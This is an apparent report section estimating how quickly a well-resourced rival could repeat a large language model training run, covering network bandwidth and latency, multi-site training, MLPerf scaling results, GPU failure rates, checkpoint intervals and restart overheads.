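Recent measurements support the view that bandwidth becomes a limit before latency does, at least on clusters of a few thousand GPUs. Bonato, Rastegari and colleagues (*Provisioning Networks for AI Supercomputers*, 2026) recorded every message in training and inference jobs on up to 4,096 GPUs, then calculated how long the jobs would have taken on networks with different latency and bandwidth. Llama 70B was mostly limited by bandwidth and became sensitive to latency only when latency was very high. Other workloads, including xAI's Grok-1, would have run at almost the same speed over a wide range of networks.

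Their method also directly counts the delays that occur in sequence. Each extra microsecond of latency slows a job by one microsecond for every message between servers on its longest chain of dependent operations. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's 4L is a theoretical count of the same kind. The calculation gives a lower limit on the time, but it replays the schedule that the software chose on the original network, and the software might choose a different schedule on another network.

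*NIXT* (2026), which describes a tool for monitoring communication during training, measured NVIDIA's 15-billion-parameter Nemotron-4 on 16 to 2,048 GPUs. The bandwidth of large messages barely changed as the number of GPUs increased, and total traffic grew because more groups of GPUs were making the same exchanges. However, the H100 calculation is for a cluster 100 times as large as the largest one measured.

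*Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji et al., 2025) describes the communication software that Meta wrote for its Llama 4 models. A cluster of more than 100,000 GPUs often needs several buildings, and latency rises with distance. Compared with messages inside a rack, messages took 7 times as long between racks in the same zone, 15 times as long between zones and 30 times as long between buildings.

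NVIDIA's standard communication software copied data through small buffers on each GPU and sent it in pieces of 128 to 512 kilobytes, which were too small to use a long link's full capacity. The copying also took up processing power and memory bandwidth that the GPUs needed for training. Meta's engineers wrote software that sends data directly from its original location in memory and limits how much is in transit at once to avoid congesting the switches. This shortened Llama 4's training steps by up to 12%.

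So at the scale where the gain was largest, delays that software could remove took up at least 12% of the original step time. That loss is noticeable but far from a hard limit. It occurred even though the cluster's engineers had already placed the most frequent exchanges on the fastest links, with only the gradients and some of the pipeline traffic travelling further.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's calculation assumes that any server can reach any other at full speed, but in Meta's network, the links between zones and between buildings can carry only 1/2.8 of the traffic that the GPUs could send, up from 1/7 for Llama 3. In the arrangement with 262,000 GPUs, each copy of the model would occupy about 2,300 GPUs, few enough to stay in one zone, but the copies would have to exchange gradients between zones. The exchange would take about 14 milliseconds at full speed and 39 milliseconds over Meta's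 links between zones. Those 39 milliseconds are a quarter of a step at the chips' peak rate and a tenth at Meta's MFU. Some of the exchange can overlap with the backward pass, since the gradients of the last layers are ready first.

### Training across several sites

A cluster of 262,000 H100s would need about 540 megawatts, including Epoch AI's allowances for the rest of the servers, other equipment and cooling. A rival may not have that much power in one place. Data parallelism would let it divide a run between sites, because each site can hold complete copies of the model and needs to exchange gradients with the others only once per step.

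Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings in this way, and NVIDIA tested the approach with a 340-billion-parameter model at two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart. Epoch examined whether the approach would work for a much larger cluster, with 10 gigawatts spread over 23 sites in the eastern United States. The sites would be next to gas power plants with spare capacity, and 4,800 kilometres of optical fibre would connect them in a ring.

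The example run lasts 100 days and trains a model with 72 trillion parameters on 2,000 trillion tokens. Epoch extrapolates a published law to get a batch size of 1.1 billion tokens, so the run has about 1.8 million steps of 4.8 seconds each. Once per step, the sites must send their gradients round the ring. Light takes about 5 microseconds to travel through a kilometre of fibre, so it takes 24 milliseconds to go round the whole ring. Sending the gradients, about 1.1 million gigabits, over links of 6 million gigabits per second takes another 190 milliseconds. The total of roughly 220 milliseconds is less than 5% of the step, so communication would lengthen the run by at most five days.

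The links would be about 30 times faster than MAREA, a transatlantic cable, but Epoch estimates that the whole network would cost only $410 million. Building the data centres would cost about $90 billion, and the racks another $150 billion. The batch size is the least reliable number in this calculation, because it comes from extrapolating the law to far more text than anyone had trained on when its exponent was measured. Smaller batches would mean more steps, and each step would have to include the same exchange.

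The delay matters more in a shorter run, because each step takes less time. On Epoch's network, Llama 3's gradients would take about 1 millisecond to transmit, because the model is much smaller, but the ring would still take 24 milliseconds. Over 930,000 steps, this would add about six and a half hours. If 262,000 GPUs worked at Meta's MFU, the run would lengthen from 4.2 days to about 4.5. At their peak rate, it would lengthen from 1.7 days to 2.

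Distance would therefore matter little to a rival trying to finish the run in a week, but a good deal to one aiming for a few hours. The run could also use two sites instead of 23. If they were 1,000 kilometres apart, a round trip would take 10 milliseconds, which adds up to less than three hours over the whole run. Three of the 23 power plants on Epoch's list each have enough spare capacity to run all 262,000 GPUs.

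Epoch expects developers to prefer single large campuses anyway. Long links can fail, and engineers have to coordinate checkpoints and schedules between sites. Some future training methods may also need more communication than data parallelism does, so a cluster spread over several states could not use them.

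## Timed tests of one training job on growing numbers of chips

The best public timings of one training job on different numbers of chips come from MLPerf Training, a set of tests that the engineering consortium MLCommons runs about every six months. Companies train the same model on the same text until it reaches the same quality, then submit their times. MLCommons fixes most of the training recipe, so these tests are the closest thing to a controlled experiment on the effect of adding chips. Production runs differ in both recipe and hardware, so it is hard to tell from them how much extra chips help.

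### What the clock measures

Two of the tests use large dense models. The older one uses GPT-3 175B, and its replacement uses Llama 3.1 405B, from Meta's 2024 run. According to MLCommons' *About MLPerf Training*, submitters start from a checkpoint and train until the model's loss on 5,760 held-out sequences reaches a target. Each submitter runs the Llama test three times, and MLCommons reports the median. The clock starts only after the software has loaded and warmed up, according to NVIDIA's guide to reproducing its results.

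The Llama test starts from Meta's finished model with a new tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens, and submitters time how long the model takes to adapt to the new tokens. MLCommons replaced the tokenizer because the finished model had nothing left to learn from the test's web text. The new one has a vocabulary of 32,000 instead of 128,000. MLCommons had first tried its own checkpoint, trained on 32 billion tokens, but runs that resumed from it needed very different amounts of text to reach the target.

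The test covers a tiny part of a full run. NVIDIA's submission on 512 H100s took 269 minutes. NVIDIA's separate timings of the same model imply about 319 tokens per second per H100, so the 512 chips would have processed roughly 2.6 billion tokens. Meta's full training run used 15.6 trillion, about 6,000 times as many.

Submitters may choose the batch size, and a formula then sets the learning rate. Training with a larger batch can take more text, so MLCommons uses reference convergence points, which record how much text its own reference program needed. Dell Technologies' *MLPerf training introduction* describes a checker that compares each submission with these points and guards against faster convergence than the reference, so nobody can win by finding settings that need unusually little text.

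### Results from 2023 to 2026

The table pairs results on the same kind of chip. Scaling efficiency is the speed-up divided by the factor by which the number of chips grew, so it is 100% if doubling the chips halves the training time. The times come from NVIDIA's posts on each round and from submitters' statements in MLCommons' *Supplemental Results Discussion for MLPerf Training v6.0* (2026).

| Model and chip | Round | Chips | Minutes | Speed-up per doubling | Scaling efficiency |
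|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 175B, H100 | Jun 2023 to Nov 2023 | 3,584 → 10,752 | 10.9 → 3.92 | 1.91 | 93% |
| GPT-3 175B, H100 | Jun 2023 to Jun 2024 | 3,584 → 11,616 | 10.9 → 3.4 | 1.99 | 99% |
| Llama 405B, H100 | Jun 2025 | 512 → 8,192 (probably) | 269 → 20.8 | 1.90 | 81% |
| Llama 405B, Blackwell | Jun 2025 | 512 → 2,496 | 121 → about 27.4 | 1.92 | 91% |
| Llama 405B, Blackwell | Nov 2025 | 512 → 5,120 | about 85 → 10 | 1.90 | 85% |
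| Llama 405B, Blackwell | Nov 2025 | 2,560 → 5,120 | 18.79 → 10 | 1.88 | 94% |
| Llama 405B, Blackwell | Nov 2025 to Jun 2026 | 5,120 → 8,192 | 10 → 7.07 | 1.67 | 88% |
| DeepSeek-V3 671B, Blackwell Ultra | Jun 2026 | 2,048 → 4,096 | 5.54 → 3.09 | 1.79 | 90% |
| DeepSeek-V3 671B, Blackwell Ultra | Jun 2026 | 4,096 → 8,192 | 3.09 → 2.02 | 1.53 | 76% |

Blackwell is the generation after Hopper, which includes the H100, and Blackwell Ultra is a faster version of Blackwell. The two times marked "about" are calculated from NVIDIA's reports that performance per Blackwell chip rose by 42% between the two 2025 rounds and that scaling from 512 to 5,120 chips was 85% efficient.

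In June 2025, NVIDIA listed 20.8 minutes as its fastest time on the Llama test but did not say how many chips it used. Its largest Blackwell submission, on 2,496 chips, took longer. XPU.pub's *Mario Kart with Llamas* reports that NVIDIA also ran the test on 512 to 8,192 H100s, so the 20.8-minute run most likely used 8,192 H100s.

For Llama 405B, each doubling of the chips within a round made the test about 1.9 times faster, up to thousands of chips. DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model, scaled less well. Four times as many chips made the run only 2.7 times faster, and the second doubling helped much less than the first, though CoreWeave, the cloud provider that submitted those results, describes the scaling as "near-linear". Small models can also scale poorly, because each chip soon has too little work to do. Cisco reported 76–80% efficiency when it doubled the chips on models of 8 and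 20 billion parameters.

### Newer chips, better software and more chips

The 99% figure for GPT-3 is misleading because it compares results a year apart. In June 2024, NVIDIA used only 8% more chips than in November 2023 but finished 15% faster, so part of the gain must have come from something else, most likely better software.

The slowest NVIDIA time for Llama in the table is 269 minutes, on 512 H100 (Hopper) chips in June 2025. A year later, Microsoft's Azure cloud finished in 7.07 minutes on 8,192 Blackwell chips, 38 times faster. This speedup has three causes. First, 512 Blackwell chips were 2.2 times faster than 512 Hopper chips in the same round. Second, a few months of further work on software and number formats made 512 Blackwell chips about 1.4 times faster again. The remaining factor of about 12 comes from using 16 times as many chips, an efficiency of 75%.

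The true figure may be a little lower, because Azure's run used newer software than the 512-chip run it is compared with. NVIDIA says software improvements raised the speed of DeepSeek-V3 training on unchanged Blackwell Ultra chips from 1,298 to 1,648 TFLOP/s per GPU in three months.

Some of the 1.4-fold gain came from 4-bit numbers, which NVIDIA used for all but the last few steps. Blackwell's peak rate is twice as high with 4-bit numbers as with 8-bit ones. The model reached the target loss this way after a few billion tokens, which is weak evidence that the method would preserve quality over trillions.

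### Extra text and slower chips

Efficiency can fall below 100% because the larger cluster processes more text or because its chips run slower. In the H100 results, the 8,192 chips used 24% more total chip-time than the 512 chips. The larger cluster therefore processed at most 24% more text, the amount if every chip kept its speed.

But in NVIDIA's step timings, each H100 was about 9% slower in a cluster of 2,304 than in one of 576. If the chips in the MLPerf run slowed by the same amount, the estimate of extra text falls to about 13%, and it falls further if they slowed more. Testing the model's loss during the run also takes time, so communication and other overheads probably account for at least half of the lost efficiency.

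The batch does not seem to have grown much with the cluster. NVIDIA's 512-chip Blackwell run used 896 sequences per batch, or 7.3 million tokens. *Azure Sets a New Performance Record for LLM Training Benchmark* (azinheidarshenas, 2026) reports a step time of 1.27 seconds on 8,192 chips, from which Azure's batch size can be estimated. At Blackwell's June 2025 speed, the cluster would process about 7.4 million tokens in that time, or about 10.5 million with the 42% improvement. So Azure used 16 times as many chips with a batch at most about 1.5 times as large, and nearly all of the speed-up came from splitting each step into smaller pieces.

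Azure could do this because it kept most of the traffic inside racks. NVIDIA's June 2025 layout put one copy of the model on 64 of a rack's 72 GPUs, splitting each layer into four blocks, each sequence into two parts and the model into eight pipeline stages, so only gradients left the rack. Azure followed the same principle, and traffic between racks delayed each step by only about 20 milliseconds, or 1.6%. This fits the calculation that links between servers matter much less on rack-scale hardware, though Azure's cluster was far smaller than the calculated limit.

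The blog post also reports "99.8% weak scaling efficiency", which is a much easier test. Azure went from 7,168 to 8,192 chips with the same work per chip, and the step time stayed at 1.27 seconds. Because the batch grew with the cluster, the result does not show whether the model learns faster. An increase of one-seventh in chips is also too small to show much about scaling.

### Wasted text in the standard settings

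Because the batch stays roughly the same size on small and large clusters, any text it wastes is wasted on both, so the scaling efficiency doesn't measure this loss, which may be large. HPE ran the Llama test on a single rack of Blackwell Ultra chips in MLPerf's open division, where submitters can change the settings. The test initially took 475 minutes. Cutting the number of warm-up steps, during which the learning rate rises gradually, reduced the time to 158 minutes, and also making the batch smaller reduced it to 50 minutes.

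A rack processes tokens at about the same speed whatever the batch size, so the smaller batch must have reached the target with roughly a third of the text. The batch-size experiments would predict this for a short run. Zhang and colleagues' fit gives a critical batch size of about half a million tokens for a run of 2.6 billion tokens, less than a tenth of the batch size NVIDIA used. But their fit describes training from scratch, and the MLPerf test adapts an already trained model.

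HPE's results also show that an inefficient baseline can make scaling look better than it is. CoreWeave finished the test in 9.77 minutes on 4,096 Blackwell Ultra chips. That is 49 times faster than HPE's first result of 475 minutes, on 57 times as many chips, an efficiency of 85% if HPE used all 72 chips in its rack. It is only five times faster than HPE's best time, though that comparison is unfair to CoreWeave, which might also have gained from fewer warm-up steps.

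### From a step time to a full run

The formula that counts steps turns NVIDIA's step timings for Llama 3.1 405B into days for a full run.

With 2,304 H100s and 8-bit numbers, a step takes 12.35 seconds and processes 1,008 sequences of 8,192 tokens. This is 668,626 tokens per second, or 17.3 days per trillion tokens. At that rate, Meta's full 15.6 trillion tokens of text would take about 270 days.

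| H100s | Sequences per batch | Seconds per step | Days per trillion tokens | Days for 15.6 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 576 | 252 | 11.24 | 63.0 | 983 |
| 1,152 | 504 | 11.31 | 31.7 | 495 |
| 2,304 | 1,008 | 12.35 | 17.3 | 270 |

The first doubling almost halved the time, and the second made the run 1.83 times faster. With 16-bit numbers, the step time barely rose over the same range. A chip that calculates faster spends a larger share of each step on communication, so a number format that speeds up calculation can make scaling look worse even as it shortens the run.

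Meta had 16,384 H100s, about seven times as many as the largest cluster in the table. On that many chips, the 8-bit run would take 38 days if each chip kept its speed, or 49 days if every further doubling gave a speed-up of 1.83. Meta needed 67 uninterrupted days with 16-bit numbers. The conversion also treats every token as equally useful at any batch size, which is reasonable here because NVIDIA's largest batch is half of Meta's.

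By the same arithmetic, at the speed of Azure's record (7.4 to 10.5 million tokens per 1.27-second step), 8,192 Blackwell chips would need about 22 to 31 days to train on 15.6 trillion tokens, without stoppages. In its post on the June 2026 round, NVIDIA claims that such clusters let companies shorten training cycles of several months to "a matter of minutes or hours". The minutes refer to the test, and the full job would still take weeks on the same hardware.

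The test times also give a second estimate of the part of a step that extra chips do not shorten. NVIDIA's times of 18.79 minutes on 2,560 chips and 10 minutes on 5,120 imply a fixed part of about 1.2 minutes per run. A run takes roughly 330 to 360 steps, so the fixed part is about 0.2 seconds per step, compared with 0.6 to 0.9 seconds from Meta's timings on H100s. Over a million steps, it would total about two and a half days. But the 10-minute figure is rounded, and an error of up to half a minute either way could put the total anywhere from half a day to four and a half days. The test times also include pauses to measure the loss, which a full run makes much less often.

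### Limits of the tests

A test that lasts seven minutes will usually finish before any chip fails. Even the 269-minute run is short compared with a production run, and the measured time excludes software loading, which a full run has to repeat at every restart. NVIDIA recommends leaving some of a rack's 18 nodes out of any one job so that a single failure doesn't stop the whole rack's work.

The results also come from the best teams working on one narrow problem. NVIDIA tunes its settings for each cluster size, both for speed and for how quickly the model learns, and warns that they may not work as well at another size. The companies that submit results sell chips, servers or cloud computing, so they have a strong incentive to publish their best times. A rival's first large run would probably be slower, although NVIDIA releases much of its software for others to build on.

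The largest cluster in these results has 11,616 H100s, and the largest Blackwell cluster has 8,192 chips, but Meta designed its Llama 4 communication software for more than 100,000 GPUs. Going from 8,192 chips to about 131,000 takes four doublings. If each doubling made a run 1.9 times faster, the four together would make it 13 times faster. At 1.53 times per doubling, the last figure for DeepSeek-V3, they would make it five and a half times faster.

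## Failures, restarts and lost time in recorded runs

Engineers can ignore broken chips in a seven-minute benchmark but not in a two-month run. In ordinary pretraining, a single failed GPU stops all the others until engineers or their software find the fault, replace the machine and restart the run from the last checkpoint.

### Meta's log for Llama 3

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports 466 interruptions in a 54-day window of pretraining Meta's 405B model. Meta planned 47 of them, for firmware upgrades and changes to the run's settings or data. The other 419 were unexpected, or about one every three hours.

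| Cause of unexpected interruption | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty GPU | 148 | 35% |
| GPU memory | 91 | 22% |
| Other GPU faults | 29 | 7% |
| Software | 56 | 13% |
| Network switches and cables | 35 | 8% |
| Unplanned server maintenance | 32 | 8% |
| Other server parts | 21 | 5% |
| Communication time-outs of unknown cause | 7 | 2% |

The shares in the table are calculated from Meta's counts. Meta reports 30.1% for faulty GPUs and 58.7% for all GPU problems, but faulty GPUs caused 148 of the 419 interruptions, or 35%, and all GPU causes add up to 64%. The 30.1% is probably a misprint that carried over into the 58.7% total.

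Automated systems handled all but three of the interruptions without significant help from engineers, and Meta lost less than 10% of the run's time. If the interruptions caused all of that loss, each one took at most 17 minutes on average, including the time spent repeating work.

Other problems slow a run without stopping it, so they lower MFU but don't show up as interruptions. One slow GPU can hold back thousands of others, and it is hard to find because it still appears to work. Speed also varied by 1–2% over the day because the GPUs ran slower in the midday heat.

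### The failure rate per chip

Over 54 days, 16,384 GPUs provide 21.2 million GPU-hours, so 419 unexpected interruptions amount to one per 50,700 GPU-hours. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* rounds this to 50,000 and treats it as the failure rate of a single H100. This is a little misleading, because the count includes software bugs and network faults. The 268 GPU problems alone amount to one per 79,000 GPU-hours, close to the 80,000 that *FFTrainer* (2025) gives for a GPU. The higher total rate is the right one for estimating the length of a run, since software crashes stop training too.

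*Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024), Meta's study of its research clusters, reports 6.50 failures per 1,000 server-days on one cluster and 2.34 on another. With eight GPUs per server, those rates are one failure per 30,000 and 82,000 GPU-hours. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 server-days for a later Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs. That is one per 83,000 GPU-hours, but with so many GPUs the job still stopped about every 2.6 hours.

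Records from smaller clusters vary more widely. *LLM360 K2* (2025) reports hardware problems almost every week during the training of an open 65-billion-parameter model on 480 GPUs. *Unicron* (2024), a study of Alibaba's cloud, reports one to seven failures a week for a typical set of 128 GPUs. The worst large-model record is for OPT-175B, whose training was interrupted more than 40 times in two weeks on 992 GPUs and lost 56% of the time, according to the survey *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024).

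ByteDance's *MegaScale* (2024) reports more than 100 recoveries in a production run of several weeks. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports 97% effective training time over three months on 9,600 GPUs.

| Job or cluster | GPUs | GPU-hours per failure | Effective training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba cloud | 128 | 3,000–21,500 | – |
| LLM360 K2 | 480 | about 80,000 | – |
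| OPT-175B | 992 | at most 8,300 | 44% |
| ByteDance production job | 9,600 | – | 97% |
| Llama 3 405B | 16,384 | 51,000 | above 90% |
| Meta research clusters | various | 30,000 and 82,000 | about 90% for the largest jobs |
| Later Meta job | about 32,000 | 83,000 | 95–97% |
| Meta, largest scale | about 100,000 | 30,000 | 44% (estimate) |

These records don't all count the same events. K2's engineers mention only hardware problems, for example, while Meta counts anything that stops the job. Differences in effective time also depend as much on how quickly each team restarted as on how often its chips failed. Still, the interruption rates for Meta's clusters of thousands of GPUs all lie within a factor of three, and one interruption per 50,000 GPU-hours is near the middle.

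For a short run, the most important question is whether the failure rate per chip stays the same as the cluster grows. Lee, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SPARe*, cite evidence that it does for jobs of more than 32 GPUs, with the time between failures falling in proportion to the number of GPUs. Meta's largest cluster did worse. Salpekar and colleagues put the time between failures on 100,000 GPUs at 18 minutes, whereas the failure rate on 32,000 would imply about 50. They don't explain the difference. The hardware's age may be the cause, since Epoch AI notes that new hardware usually fails more often during a break-in period. If so, a rival that had just built a very large cluster would face the same problem.

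### How often to save a checkpoint

Saving a checkpoint often wastes time on saving, and saving rarely means more work to repeat after a failure. Suppose that a save takes c seconds, the engineers save every t seconds and a failure comes every M seconds on average. Saving uses a share c ÷ t of the time. A failure strikes, on average, halfway between two saves, so each one destroys t ÷ 2 seconds of work. In total,

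share of time lost = c ÷ t + t ÷ (2M)

The first term falls as t grows and the second rises, and their sum is smallest when they are equal. This happens at

t = √(2 × c × M), where the share lost is √(2 × c ÷ M)

Engineers call this the Young-Daly rule, after John Young, who published it in 1974, and John Daly, who refined it in 2006.

Epoch AI estimates that a Llama 3 checkpoint holds three four-byte numbers for each of the model's 405 billion parameters, or 4.86 terabytes. Meta's storage could write 2 terabytes per second, so a save would take about 2.4 seconds. Epoch also considers copying each GPU's state over the network into the memory of four other GPUs, which would take 0.32 seconds. The table applies the rule to Meta's cluster and to a cluster of 260,000 GPUs, which is about the largest that could train Llama 3 efficiently according to the communication estimates.

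| | 16,384 GPUs | 260,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Time between failures | 3.1 hours | 11.5 minutes |
| Best interval, saving to storage | 3.9 minutes | 58 seconds |
| Time lost | 2.1% | 8.4% |
| Best interval, saving to other GPUs' memory | 84 seconds | 21 seconds |
| Time lost | 0.8% | 3.0% |

The share of time lost grows as the square root of the failure rate, so sixteen times as many chips only quadruple it. It depends just as much on how long each save takes. With the 60-second saves that Lee and colleagues assume for a 10-trillion-parameter model, the loss would be about 10% on the smaller cluster and more than 40% on the larger one. But ByteDance's system adds less than 0.9% to the training time even though it saves a checkpoint at every step, which nearly eliminates repeated work.

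Saving more often does nothing to shorten the restart itself. Lee and colleagues use a version of the rule that includes the restart time R:

effective training time = M × (1 − c ÷ t) ÷ (M + t ÷ 2 + R)

The best interval is then t = c + √(c² + 2 × c × (M + R)). With 2.4-second saves and ten-minute restarts, the formula gives an effective training time of 93% on 16,384 GPUs, which is consistent with Meta's figure of more than 90%, but only 50% on 260,000 GPUs. Cutting the restart to one minute would raise these figures to 97% and 85%, respectively.

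### What happens during a restart

In Meta's measurements on up to 98,000 GPUs, finding replacement machines could take five of the ten minutes if the job released all its machines and requested new ones. Engineers avoid most of this delay by keeping a few machines on standby. K2's team kept 4 spare servers for the 60 in use, and in ByteDance's tests on 16,384 GPUs, standby machines made recovery up to 11 times faster.

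The GPUs then have to set up their connections to one another. Meta's customised software took 17 seconds to do this on 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds on 98,000. Less specialised software can be far slower, and *FFTrainer* mentions a delay of more than 1,000 seconds on 2,048 GPUs. Starting the training software and loading the checkpoint take roughly the same time at any scale. The first step after a restart can take several minutes, compared with the usual 20 seconds, because the software has to compile code and prepare the next batches of text.

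Recovery can't start until the fault is detected. ByteDance's engineers usually detect a failure that produces an error message within about a minute, and finding the machine responsible takes 2 to 15 minutes more. Hangs, in which the job stops without an error, are harder to detect and trace. The standard communication software can wait 30 or 60 minutes before it reports a hang, and ByteDance's engineers once spent more than an hour and a half tracing one.

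The hardest faults to find occur when chips compute wrong numbers without reporting an error. On Meta's 32,000-GPU job, 37 interruptions came from such errors or from invalid numerical results, and engineers traced them all to seven servers. The investigations took from several hours to several days, though training does not necessarily have to wait for them.

### Why restarts set a floor

A cluster with 16 times as many chips fails 16 times as often but needs only a sixteenth of the time, so the number of failures in a run stays the same. Meta used 30.84 million GPU-hours for Llama 3 405B. At one failure per 50,000 GPU-hours, a cluster of any size repeating the run with the same GPU-hours should expect about 617 failures. Each failure stops the whole cluster, so ten-minute restarts would take 4.3 days in total, and one-minute restarts about ten hours.

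The next table adds the time for these restarts to the 67 days of uninterrupted computing on Meta's cluster. It assumes that each chip in a larger cluster runs as fast as each chip did in Meta's, and it leaves out the time spent saving progress and repeating work.

| GPUs | Time between failures | Days of arithmetic | Days with ten-minute restarts | Days with one-minute restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
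| 16,384 | 3.1 hours | 67 | 71 | 67 |
| 65,536 | 46 minutes | 17 | 21 | 17 |
| 131,072 | 23 minutes | 8.4 | 12.7 | 8.8 |
| 262,144 | 11 minutes | 4.2 | 8.5 | 4.6 |
| No limit | – | 0 | 4.3 | 0.4 |

On Meta's cluster, restarts add little to a two-month run. On 262,144 GPUs, ten-minute restarts double the length of the run, and adding more chips cannot remove them. The minimum run length set by restarts is far higher than the few hours set by latency.

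The count of 617 could be high, because Meta's GPU-hours include its own stoppages. Counting only the GPU-hours of uninterrupted computation would give about 530 failures. The failure rate per chip is also uncertain. With ten-minute restarts, a repeat of Llama 3 would have about 370 failures and lose 2.6 days at the rate of Meta's 32,000-GPU job, or about 1,030 failures and 7.1 days at the rate of its 100,000-GPU cluster. The count also scales with the GPU-hours a run needs. It would double if chips on a large cluster spent half their time waiting for data, and halve if chips were twice as fast and equally reliable.

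The floor also assumes that nothing fails during a restart. If chips fail at the same rate while the cluster restarts, and every such failure forces the restart to begin again, a ten-minute restart on 260,000 GPUs takes 16 minutes on average. The total then rises from 4.3 days to 6.8 days. Under these assumptions, the shortest run would take about 11 days, on 250,000 to 300,000 GPUs. A larger cluster would finish later because failed restarts would take up more time than the extra chips saved.

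Some stoppages increase with the number of days a run lasts rather than the GPU-hours it uses. Meta's 47 planned interruptions came nearly once a day. At that rate, a one-week run would have only about six, and engineers could probably postpone some of them until the end.

### Epoch's case that failures will not limit scaling

Epoch AI argues that hardware failures set no practical limit on the size of training clusters. Training becomes infeasible when the average time between failures is about as short as the time it takes to save a checkpoint, because the run keeps hardly any progress. Epoch estimates that with 2.5-second saves and one failure per 50,000 GPU-hours, this happens at about 70 million GPUs. Saving to other GPUs' memory raises the limit to about 560 million. Developers with clusters that size would train larger models, which take longer to save, but total network bandwidth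 also grows with the cluster. Allowing for both, Epoch puts the limit at 94 billion GPUs or more.

Epoch estimates that about 20 servers would fail every hour in a cluster of a million GPUs. If each took a day to replace, 480 spare servers would be enough, less than 0.4% of the cluster. The same calculation for 260,000 GPUs gives about 125 spare servers, so spares would cost a rival very little.

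Epoch's formula for time lost to failures leaves out recovery, although Epoch lists it as one of the three sources of lost time and roughly estimates that loading Llama 3's checkpoint onto all the GPUs would take about five minutes. On Meta's cluster, spending five minutes on this every three hours would lose 2.8% of the time, more than the 2.1% Epoch gives for saving and repeated work together.

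Applying Epoch's own test to restarts means finding the cluster size at which the time between failures equals the restart time. That size is 3 million GPUs for one-minute restarts, 300,000 for ten-minute restarts and 50,000 for hour-long restarts. These limits are about 20 to 1,400 times lower than 70 million GPUs, and the ten-minute limit is about the size of the cluster a rival would want for a very short run.

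Meta's experience supports this objection. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that ordinary training on 100,000 GPUs would lose ten of every 18 minutes to restarts, leaving an effective training time of 44%. They count the restart as part of the 18 minutes; if a failure came after every 18 minutes of actual training, effective training time would be 64%. In both cases the loss is many times the 5% that Epoch's formula gives for a model of Llama 3's size on that many GPUs.

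Epoch's conclusion could still hold if engineers found a way to restart part of the cluster while the rest kept training. Epoch's proposal to copy each GPU's state into other GPUs' memory is a step towards this, because a spare machine could load what it needs directly from those GPUs. According to Epoch, Google DeepMind used a similar method for Gemini.

### Training through failures

Meta has tested such a method at full scale. Its engineers ran 12 copies of a model with several trillion parameters on 98,000 H100s, with 8,192 GPUs for each copy. When a chip fails, only its copy restarts, and the other 11 continue with a smaller batch. When the failed copy is ready, it loads the current weights from a working copy and sends zeros in place of its gradients for one step. It receives the same combined gradients as the others, so all 12 copies are identical again after that update.

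The engineers tested this by killing one copy during training. The cluster stalled for about three minutes while it detected the failure and repeated the step, and for another 100 seconds when the copy rejoined. Salpekar and colleagues count about three minutes of stalling in all, which gives an effective training time of 80%:

(8 + 7 × 11 ÷ 12) ÷ 18 = 80%

The 8 is the number of minutes of normal training in every 18, and the 7 is the number of minutes when 11 of the 12 copies are working. (The published formula has 11 ÷ 18 instead of 11 ÷ 12, but its result matches 11 ÷ 12.) The two stalls in the test add up to nearly five minutes, which would make the figure about 72%. The formula counts less stalled time, presumably because the engineers say they have since found how to remove two 45-second delays. A bug caused one, and a system that prevents sudden changes in power use when all the GPUs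 stop at once caused the other. The engineers have not repeated the test.

If each stall lasted three minutes, the 617 failures in a repeat of the Llama 3 run would stop training for about 31 hours instead of 4.3 days. The share of time lost in Meta's test is large because its cluster fails often. Faster failure detection would shorten the stalls further, since the software waits 60 seconds before it treats a GPU as failed.

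Steps with fewer copies train on less text, which could harm the model. To check this, Meta's engineers used 256 GPUs to train models with 3 billion active parameters on 500 billion tokens. Even when they removed three copies at once for 4,000 steps, the final results were indistinguishable from those of an uninterrupted run. Nobody has shown this for a frontier model, and a second full-scale run for comparison would be very expensive.

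Google appears to use a similar approach. Salpekar and colleagues quote its Gemini 2.5 report, which says, without further details, that training now continues on fewer groups of TPUs after a local failure.

Lee and colleagues simulated an even larger cluster, with 600,000 H100s, a failure every five minutes and hour-long restarts. With checkpoints alone, the run completed only a few steps in the time that other methods needed to finish. Their method gives each copy of the model extra pieces of the batch, so that the surviving copies can compute a failed copy's share. Every step then uses the full batch, but the run took 2.3 to 2.9 times as long as it would have without failures. Simply duplicating the work made it take 3.9 to 6.1 times as long.

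The hour-long restart is a deliberately pessimistic assumption. If only the time to set up connections grew in proportion to cluster size, Meta's measurements would imply a restart of about 27 minutes on 600,000 GPUs. That is much longer than the five minutes between failures, so ordinary checkpointing would still fail.

### Stoppages by choice

People also stop runs on purpose. Manual restarts to change code or data made up 17% of the roughly 55,000 incidents ByteDance recorded over three months. A rival with a finished training recipe could avoid most of these restarts.

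Other halts come from company policy. Anthropic's delay of more than a month to protect a new model's weights lasted several times longer than all the restarts in a repeat of Llama 3 would take. More chips or faster recovery would not have shortened it. Unlike hardware failures, this delay would not affect a rival that had weaker security requirements or already had its protections in place.

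## How fast a rival with ample hardware could repeat a run

Developers often estimate training time by dividing the number of training tokens by the cluster's throughput. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* quotes Meta as saying that its LLaMA 65B model, at 380 tokens per second on each of 2,048 A100 GPUs, takes about 21 days to process a dataset of 1.4 trillion tokens. Epoch AI lists the same 21 days, so its entry probably assumes a run without stoppages. A rival that already has the recipe, the text and the chips can do the same calculation for its own cluster. The result is the shortest time it can hope for, because batch size, communication and restarts lengthen the run.

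### GPT-3 in under two hours

According to Epoch AI, the speed of the leading AI supercomputers has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2019, and xAI's Colossus could repeat GPT-3's two-week training run in under two hours. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that Colossus, in Memphis, had 200,000 AI chips in March 2025. If all of them were H100s running at Meta's 400 TFLOP/s each, they would do GPT-3's 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP in 65 minutes. At the 30% MFU that Epoch AI assumes for a much larger run, they would take 87 minutes, so the arithmetic supports the claim.

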